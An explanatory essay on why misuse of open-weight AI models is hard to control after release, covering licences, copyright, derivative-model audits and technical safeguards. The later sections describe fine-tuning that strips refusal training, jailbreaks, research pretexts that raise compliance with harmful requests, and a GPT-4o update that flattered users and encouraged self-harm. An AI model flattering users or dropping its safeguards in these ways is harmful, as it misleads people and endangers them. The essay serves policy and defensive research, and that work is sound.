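# Upstream and downstream controls on open-weight AI models: why use is hard to control after release

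## What changes when a model's weights are released?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service, such as a chat application or an API (an interface that other programs send requests to). Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and OpenAI has released models of both kinds.

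People can misuse both open-weight and closed models, for example to write malicious software or run scams. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and step in, but a developer that has published its weights mostly cannot. Many researchers conclude that restrictions on later use are hard to enforce, so developers have to apply controls before they release the weights. The strength of this argument depends on exactly what a developer gives up at release.

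### One request, to a hosted model and to a downloaded copy

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text across trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller dataset to teach it to follow instructions and, through refusal training, to decline harmful requests. Because refusals are added after pretraining, the model may well contain the knowledge it declines to give. Developers of hosted models usually also add external filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

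Suppose a user asks Kimi K3.1 Pro for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. This model is a convenient test case because it has been available both through a host and as downloadable weights. Moonshot opened it on its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights came out on 4 November, so for twelve days outsiders could reach the model only through a host.

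A host in that position has several chances to stop the request. It can require identification when the user opens an account. A filter can block the question before it reaches the model, the model can refuse, and a second filter can catch the answer. If all of that fails, the host's staff can still search the logs for a pattern across many requests that seem harmless one by one, and suspend the account. When someone finds a wording that gets past the refusals (a jailbreak), the host can patch the service once for every user. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. These controls let the host try again after a failure, but they don't make a hosted model safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

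Now the user types the same request into a copy running on a private machine.

| What a host can do | What is left once the user has a copy |
|---|---|
| Identify the user | A download page can ask for a name, but the first recipient can pass the file on |
| Filter requests and answers | The user can switch the filter off or never install it |
| Rely on the model's refusals | Refusals come with the weights, but the holder can train them away |
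| Keep logs and look for patterns | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Suspend the account | There is no account with the developer |
| Patch a weakness | The developer can publish a new version, which nobody has to install |
| Withdraw the model | Websites can delete their copies; copies already downloaded stay where they are |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives much the same list and adds that a developer's safety tests apply only to the version it tested. Others can fine-tune that version, merge it with other models or connect it to software tools. The result is usually called a derivative model, and nobody has to test it before using it.

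The last row of the table matters most. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known site for distributing model files. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way. Restricting who receives the weights does not help much either. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved applicants in early 2023, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the episode in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to show how hard such limits are to enforce.

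Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release. Waiting keeps both choices available, which gives some reason to delay whenever the risks are unclear, even if release later turns out to have been fine. But delay also withholds real benefits, including private use and independent research.

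Some control remains after release. Bengio and colleagues expect that deleting a model from a hosting site would deter many casual misusers, though not a motivated one who can find a copy elsewhere. Many people also run open-weight models on a commercial provider's servers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the provider knows which models its customers are using and could monitor that use for the developer.

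The size of the largest models is another obstacle to running them. Moonshot's Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, which means it has roughly three trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is for now mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. But this protection weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before (listed in its *Open-weight models*).

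### Open weights and open source

News reports often call all these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it with few conditions. Most open-weight developers publish neither their training data nor their training code, and some attach restrictive licences. Bengio and colleagues explain that Llama is not open source because Meta restricts its use and provides only the code for running the model, not the code for training it. The BigScience project published the weights, data and code for its model BLOOM but restricted what people may do with them.

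The missing data and code matter a great deal for research but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

### Upstream and downstream

Upstream mitigations are measures the developer takes before or at release, such as filtering training data, testing the model or choosing how to release it. Downstream mitigations are measures meant to limit use after release, such as licence terms, content filters, monitoring and takedowns.

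Some controls can't be classified as upstream or downstream by timing alone, because developers put them in place before release but they take effect afterwards. Lawyers write a licence before release, but it matters only once somebody has the model and is deciding how to use it. Tamper-resistant training, which aims to make safeguards hard to remove by later changes to the weights, also happens before release, but it is useful only if the safeguards survive those changes.

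Upstream measures change the released model itself or the decision to release it, while downstream measures act on the people who hold the model or on the software and services around it. A licence is therefore downstream, even if it was written before release, because it leaves the weights unchanged and depends on users complying or a court enforcing it. Tamper-resistant training is upstream, although showing that it works requires attacking the finished model. A filter that the developer publishes with the weights is downstream because the user can leave it out.

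The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, groups safeguards slightly differently. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* separates safeguards inside the model from those placed around it, and puts procedures in a third group. The procedures include both upstream measures, such as an outside audit before release, and downstream ones, such as halting downloads. The two techniques AISI's researchers judged most important, training data curation and audits with full access to the model, are both upstream.

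### How capable open models are

This is urgent largely because open models are months, not years, behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a leading open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released.

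The gap between open-weight and closed models does not narrow steadily in Raschka's figures. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. All these comparisons leave out models available only inside the companies that built them, so the gap to the best existing model is probably larger.

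General scores can also mislead about particular dangers. In cybersecurity, the lag appears to be longer. Barry tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for Epoch AI in October 2026, before Kimi's weights were public, and estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi roughly matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks built for testing attacks. AISI judged that the gap had broadly held while the ability freely available to anyone had risen.

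AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model had strong abilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which is a reason to treat their judgment of the safeguards with caution. Epoch AI's tests are consistent with their finding on capability. Anthropic's restrictions on its own model gave defenders about five months to prepare, but could not control other developers' models.

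### The argument in premises

The case for moving control upstream can now be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Licences and use policies seldom stop a person who has downloaded a model and intends to misuse it.
2. Technical safeguards released with the weights do not last against a holder who wants them gone.
3. Hosting platforms and governments can recover only a small part of the control that the developer gave up.
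4. Measures taken before release (choosing the training data, testing the model as a hostile user might alter it, releasing in stages, disclosing how it was made) reduce misuse, and later tampering does not cancel the effect.
5. Therefore, control over the misuse of open-weight models should shift from downstream measures to upstream ones.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that restrictions on downstream use are "both challenging to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore". Some developers do not try to impose them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that permissive licences such as Apache and MIT leave little legal room for limits on use.

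The first three premises are matters of degree. A takedown that is hard to enforce is still worth having if it stops most casual misusers, even if it stops no determined ones. However strong these premises are, they show only that downstream control is weak, not that upstream control is any better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because release is irreversible, every action before it matters more. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show that those actions will work.

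The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which experts support less confidently than the argument requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks training data curation among the best current methods for keeping a model benign when it is modified, but says that nobody yet understands which capabilities it works for. If the premise fails for some dangerous capability, the only upstream measure left is to keep the weights private, as Toh and Jain recommend for the most capable systems. People who agree that control should move upstream may therefore disagree about whether a given model should be released at all.

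The argument also assumes that a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other tools. Researchers call this added risk the marginal risk of a release. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to establish it for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk is likely to be highest when the new model is more capable than any open model before it, and close to zero when an equally capable model is already available for download. Bengio and colleagues warn against judging each release only by its marginal risk, because a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

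## Do licences and use policies bind the people who download a model?

Many developers publish an acceptable use policy, a list of things people may not do with their models. Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and found 127 distinct forbidden uses, from malware and harassment to medical advice. The 12 developers that had released the weights of their main models forbade 24.5 uses on average, against 20 for the closed developers. Klyman suggests several reasons for the difference. One is that an open developer gives up little by publishing a long list, because it often can't enforce the list against individuals.

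A use policy binds the people who download a model only if some law makes it enforceable, and the main candidates are copyright and contract. Suppose a developer forbids scams, and somebody runs the model on a private machine to write scam emails. The developer would argue under copyright law that this person had permission to copy the weights only on condition of obeying the policy, or under contract law that the person promised to obey it. So the developer needs either a copyright in the weights or an agreement with the user. It also needs terms that still cover the version of the model the scammer used, a way to detect the scam, a defendant it can identify and a remedy worth the cost of the case.

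### Apache, Llama and the Responsible AI Licenses

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence, written for software long before anyone released large language models. Meta wrote its own licences for Llama. The Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, are a family of ready-made licences that list forbidden uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a 2018 proposal. Before the RAILs, research teams that couldn't afford a custom legal agreement often had to either release a model without restrictions or not release it at all. The RAILs gave them a ready-made way to release a model with restrictions.

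| | Apache 2.0 | Llama licences | Responsible AI Licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None | Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence | A list inside the licence, which may cover medical advice or spreading verifiably false information |
| How the user agrees | No agreement needed | A click, at Meta's official download pages | Varies by site; some official pages require a click |
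| Duties when passing on a changed model | Keep the licence text and notices | Include the original terms; since Llama 3.1, also start the new model's name with "Llama" | Pass on the use restrictions |

RAILs spread quickly. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories (project pages, each holding a model's files) that used them on Hugging Face in September 2022. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24% of all repositories with a licence. Text-to-image models made up the largest group, because the image generator Stable Diffusion used a RAIL. However, RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

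A developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0 can add almost no limits later. Section 2 of the licence grants broad rights to use and modify the work, and section 4 sets conditions for passing it on but none on what the recipient does with it. A separate use policy therefore contradicts the licence. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has also published a usage policy for them. A user accused of breaking the policy could answer that the licence had already allowed the use.

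*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the description pages and licensing terms of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which give the developer no use restriction to enforce. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy. That figure excludes Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because neither their description pages nor their licences mention Alibaba's policy. People who downloaded the models in the 21.2% had some chance of learning about a policy, but a court might still refuse to enforce many of those policies.

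### Does the developer own anything it can license?

Copyright is useful to a licensor because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to anything. Copying protected software without permission is infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to its permission and sue people who break them. American courts have enforced open-source software licences on this basis. But this works only if the licensed material is protected by copyright.

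Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably have no copyright protection in the United States. Copyright requires a human author. People choose the training data and method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers in the file, and nobody writes them as a programmer writes code. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who then decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison applies equally well to a developer setting up a training run. Copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look very much like a procedure for turning an input into an output.

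A serious argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no human reads. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a human wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but scraping whatever is available involves little creative selection. The developer would also have to argue that the weights contain the data, which is what the copyright owners now suing AI companies claim. Copyright probably does protect the small program that runs the weights, but users can replace it with another program that does the same job.

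This is a prediction about American law, and no court has settled the question. Scholars have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. If the prediction is right, a developer can still withhold its weights, but once it has released them, it has no claim against people who got them from someone else and never agreed to its terms.

### Did the user agree to the terms?

The remaining way to bind downloaders is contract. American courts usually find a contract if a site makes the user click to accept its terms before downloading, as Meta's official pages do. Terms that are only linked from a page are less likely to bind. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court declined to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had linked from its web pages without asking anyone to accept them. A use policy that appears only on a developer's own website is even less likely to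 bind people who download the model from Hugging Face.

The greater difficulty is that contracts bind only the people who make them. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing, and that some third-party sites offer Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. Someone who gets a model this way has no agreement with the developer. The developer may have a claim against the person who uploaded the copy, if it can find them, but not against a scammer who later uses it.

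Even a user who clicked to accept a licence may have a defence called preemption. US federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. American courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit appeals court held that a simple two-party contract is generally not preempted because it binds only those who agree to it.

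The Second Circuit in New York took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that the company was using a contract to control copying, which copyright law governs. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped its users' posts.

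These cases make it harder to enforce terms that forbid training competing models. Restrictions on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable, because a ban on writing malware or impersonating people concerns harm to others more than copying. Henderson and Lemley accept that narrow, specific terms of this kind could bind users who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*, but they expect any such case to be long and hard-fought.

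### What happens to the terms when others modify the model

A RAIL requires people who modify a model to pass on its restrictions with the new version. Klyman reports a legal argument that this requirement is weak, because the people who pass the model on don't have to enforce the restrictions against later recipients, and the original developer can't sue those recipients.

Several audits have measured how often the restrictions get passed on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) took the 9,112 models on Hugging Face with more than 20 "likes" and searched for their names in Python code on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. They then checked that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it. This gave them 362,424 links between a model and an application whose licences they could compare. In 128,568 of the links, or 35.5%, the application's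 licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences, such as RAILs, carried a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues built their own licence compatibility table, which treats AI-specific licences as requiring every application to include the original terms. With the European Commission's table, which was designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2%. A permissive label on an application covers only the application's own code, and a program that fetches a model by name from Hugging Face may not be distributing the weights at all. So some of these developers may have broken no term. But the people who install their software see a permissive licence and no sign that the model inside it came with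 restrictions. Most of the conflicts are easy to fix, since in 86.4% of them the application's developer could have chosen a compatible licence.

A second audit tested compliance with a much easier duty. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who pass a work on to do little more than keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, model and application all carried a permissive label, and the researchers searched the files of each for the text and the notice. Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

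Carelessness among programmers can't be the whole explanation, because 74.2% of the applications had both items for their own code. The researchers point to the design of the two platforms. GitHub users expect to find a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face displays the licence as a label on the model's page. None of the licences in this audit restricts use, so the audit offers no direct evidence about use policies. But developers pass on use restrictions through the same files and labels. If most people lose a notice that takes no effort to keep, they are unlikely to do better with terms that limit what they and their customers can do.

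### How fast evidence of a restriction disappears

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how use restrictions are lost over many generations of models. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about a million links between a parent model and a model derived from it. A program then searched each model's licence text, or its licence label where there was no text, for restrictions on harmful use. Its results agreed well with the researchers' separate check of 200 licences.

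They started from original models that carried such restrictions and asked what share of the descendants still showed them at each further step. The share fell by half every 1.31 steps. If every original model shows its restrictions, the share left after n steps is

share left = 2^(−n/1.31)

The formula predicts that about 59% of models, or 2^(−0.76), still publicly show the original restrictions after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and 7% after five. Three steps could mean that one person fine-tunes a RAIL-licensed model, a second compresses the result to run on a laptop and a third merges the compressed version with another model. The formula is a smooth curve that fits the overall pattern in the data closely, but individual model families lose their restrictions faster or slower.

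Xu and colleagues separately measured whether an outsider could tell from public records what rules apply to a model. They counted the answer as no if the model had no recognisable licence, or if its own licence was clear but the records of its ancestors were missing or in conflict. They report a "governance horizon" of seven generations, which is the first generation at which outsiders could tell for 20% of models or fewer. The share was 26% at six generations from the original model and 9% at seven.

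A model can count as auditable without keeping any of the licence restrictions on the model it came from. For example, an MIT-licensed model descended from a RAIL-licensed one is auditable if all the records are complete, because an auditor can see that the restrictions are gone.

The seven-generation horizon depends heavily on the 20% threshold. Even one step from the original, outsiders could determine the rules for only 38% of models, so a 40% threshold would put the horizon at one generation.

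Licence terms seem to persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues made a rough comparison with the Python Package Index, a library of software packages. They started from packages with strict "copyleft" licences, which require modified versions to stay open, and followed the packages that depend on them. Average strictness fell by more than half within two steps, then levelled off. Each of these packages has a machine-readable list of its dependencies, so the link to the original stays visible. However, copyleft differs from use restrictions, and the comparison is better evidence about record-keeping than about whether people obey licences.

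The researchers then simulated rules that a hosting platform might impose. One rule gave each model without a licence the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Applying it to half of the unlicensed models left the horizon at seven generations, and the horizon passed 30 only when the rule covered nearly all of them. Many models have no ancestor with a stated licence, so the rule cannot assign them any terms.

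A second rule required every model to declare a licence and treated a model as restricted if its ancestors' records gave no licence. The average horizon rose to 8.5 generations when the rule covered half of the unlicensed models and to 19.8 when it covered three quarters. Part of this increase follows by definition, because the rule counts missing records as restrictions. The rule can't show what the original developer wanted or give the developer any new legal right. Xu and colleagues conclude that restrictions will last for more generations only if the record is attached to the model itself, for example as a cryptographic signature, and they say that such methods are at an early stage.

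The study covers only public evidence on one site. A legal duty can remain after its documentation is lost, and a visible restriction may still be unenforceable. But a developer that wants to sue over a fourth-generation descendant of its model has to prove that the descendant came from its model and that the user knew about the terms. For most such models, the public record would not help much.

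### Finding the breach, the defendant and a remedy

To enforce its terms, the developer must also learn that somebody has broken them. When somebody runs a private copy, the developer usually finds out only if the results appear in public.

Intimate images made without the subject's consent are a good test of licence enforcement because they turn up in public. The licences of Stable Diffusion and most similar image generators forbid making them, but large numbers of people have used these models to do so. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms. In August 2024, the San Francisco city attorney sued over websites that used modified open models to produce such images, but the suit relied on California's business law rather than a licence. The defendants ran public websites, so the city had somebody to sue. It is much harder to sue a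 person who makes the same images at home and shares them under a false name.

Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers have little interest in persuading judges to enforce online terms strictly, because they train their models on pages scraped from the web, sometimes against the websites' own terms, and many are defending lawsuits over it. A developer that sued over its licence would also risk losing, which would show everyone that the licence has no force. These reasons explain the developers' inaction better than legal costs do, since some developers are among the largest companies in the world.

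A developer that sued the scammer for breach of the licence and won would normally recover only its own losses, but the people who lost money are the scam's victims. The developer could also cancel the licence, but the scammer would still have the file. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, nevertheless relies on cancellation. It requires developers to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. That could work between two companies that deal with each other regularly, but a licensee that has downloaded the weights has to stop using them voluntarily or be ordered to by a court.

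Henderson and Lemley found little help in other American laws. The main federal law against hacking covers people who get into systems or files that are closed to them. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it no longer covers people who misuse something they were allowed to access, and someone who downloads public weights has access to all of them. Another law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has taken the view that this law does not cover getting around a model's safeguards.

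### Whom licences reach

Licences still have some effect, because many people obey terms that nobody is likely to enforce. Klyman expects private companies to comply with the use policies of open models in most cases, because they have something to lose. A company has assets that a court can seize and customers who may ask where its software came from, and its lawyers read licences before its engineers build on a model. The Llama licence gives those lawyers another reason to be careful, since it makes users cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. Klyman also suggests that some developers leave out use policies because cautious lawyers at potential customers might recommend a model without one, which would mean that companies take the terms seriously.

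This is a reasonable expectation about how companies behave, but Klyman does not measure it. The GitHub audits cast some doubt on it, since many developers there seem not to have noticed the licences of the models they used. Those audits covered public code, though, much of which may come from hobbyists and researchers, so they are weak evidence of how a bank or a hospital would behave. There is also little evidence about the cloud companies that run open models for their customers, and Klyman found little sign that they enforce the developers' policies.

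Licences therefore work best on an identifiable business that downloaded the model from an official page, clicked to accept the terms and uses the model openly. They do little to restrain an individual with a re-uploaded copy, and almost nothing to restrain somebody who is already willing to break the criminal law. Klyman also doubts that use policies change the average individual user's behaviour much.

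A licence may well prevent some of the forbidden uses that mainly businesses would pursue, such as tracking people without their consent or selling medical advice that no professional has checked. It is less useful against scams, malware and weapons, because the people who respect it are mostly people who would not have done the harm anyway. Strict terms can also hinder people trying to reduce harm. Klyman cites a survey of seven major developers with use policies, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so a researcher who tests a model by trying to make it produce harmful output may be breaking the rules. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, since a statute applies to everybody, whichever copy of the model they have.

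## Why do technical safeguards fail once others hold the weights?

Most technical safeguards work only if the person running the model leaves them in place. They can look like a stronger control than a licence because they don't depend on a court or a cooperative user. For example, a model may still refuse to write a scam email for someone who ignores its licence.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) divides safeguards into limits on what a model can do, training to refuse harmful requests, controls around the model such as filters, and rules about who may use it. Only the first two are part of the weights people download.

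### Filters and monitoring

OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that companies using these open-weight models might have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. OpenAI usually publishes a "system card", which covers a model together with its surrounding protections. It called this one a model card because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. A hospital that follows the advice gets real protection against mistakes by its staff, but a scammer has no reason to install a filter that blocks scams.

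The loss of monitoring is harder to make up for. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that it also makes it harder for investigators to trace an attack to a particular model when no outside company holds a record of what the attacker asked. Labels on AI-generated content are unreliable for a similar reason. Tse and colleagues explain that a host can mark each text or image as it leaves the server. A private user can skip that step, and can also use fine-tuning to remove a mark that the developer trained into the weights.

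Research may restore some of this visibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as a priority, on the grounds that prevention alone is not reliable once weights are public. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use only the weights to infer which models descend from which. These methods could help identify altered copies that people publish, but they can't reveal what someone does with a copy on a private machine.

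### Patching and recall

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how much a host can do after a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night, staff removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which reached everyone about 24 hours later without users having to install anything.

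OpenAI's tests before launch had not caught the model's flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It found the fault by watching people use the model. This complicates the case for upstream control, because a developer that misses a fault before publishing weights also loses much of the usage data that would have revealed it.

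When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI could still publish a corrected version. A bank using the model would have good reason to install it, but someone exploiting the flaw would want to keep the old copy. Patches for open-weight models are therefore more useful against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

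Even the protection against accidents is incomplete. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications are built on a few open models, so one uncorrected flaw can make many products fail at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their hosts watch for probing.

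### What refusal training leaves in the model

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves most of the knowledge in place. Dombrowski and colleagues set out to measure how much dangerous ability it hides. They first gave each model multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They then sent it openly dangerous requests and recorded how often it complied. Their measure multiplies the two results:

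effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model scores zero if it always refuses or if it knows nothing. The "safety gap" is a model's score after someone removes its safeguards minus its score before.

The researchers applied this to Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%.

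Suppose, as a simplification, that compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both of those models. The smallest model's score then rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe before the change, but the larger one is clearly more dangerous afterwards because it has more knowledge that it had been refusing to share. A developer that tests only the original version would miss this, and the error grows with model size.

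The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate the likelihood of an attack. A correct multiple-choice answer is very different from practical help with a weapon, and a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The study also covered only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training. Some alterations lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and another kind of alteration left quality almost unchanged.

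*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, covering 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights and nine kinds of tampering. The researchers counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This ruled out cases such as a Qwen model that became highly compliant but would have been of little use to a criminal, because its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Tampering still succeeded against every model. The researchers rated answers from 0 to 1 according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were, and all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective tampering. Early trials on models of 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

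People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on harmless material, its harmfulness score averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce the refusals, and nothing in the new material rewards the model for keeping them. A company that adapts a model to summarise medical notes may therefore make it less cautious without noticing. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that if the company publishes the new version or offers it as a service, malicious users can exploit the weaker refusals without altering the model themselves.

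Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

In July 2026 a counter-terrorism organisation published a pilot benchmark that included two such altered text models, which third parties had uploaded to mainstream download sites. The testers sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, with one attempt per request, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. One altered model complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal or warning but then gave the content.

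Two altered models are a very small sample, and the compliance figures measure willingness to answer, not whether the answers were correct. The pilot also found that refusals are weak even in models with intact safeguards. When testers said a request was for research instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Removing safeguards therefore adds less than the 100% figure suggests, because users can already get some requests answered by giving a plausible excuse.

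### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead, or to make the safeguards harder to undo. The first method, unlearning, is further training that aims to make a finished model lose selected knowledge, so that removing its refusals doesn't give anyone access to that knowledge. The second, tamper-resistant training, takes several forms. In one common approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. In another, the developer tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities as well.

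A company that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service can also screen customers' data, change how the training runs or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that these defences require control over the fine-tuning, which the developer of an open model gives up. Any protection for an open model therefore has to be in the weights at release.

Unlearning has so far proved easy to reverse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid it. So few examples could hardly teach a model a whole field of science, which suggests the knowledge was probably still there in some form. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to last longer, because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about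 dangerous procedures, but Casper and colleagues report that these changes do not hold reliably when questions vary and can disrupt the model's other knowledge.

Claims about tamper resistance usually concern how much harmful fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand. In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program slightly adjusts the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps.

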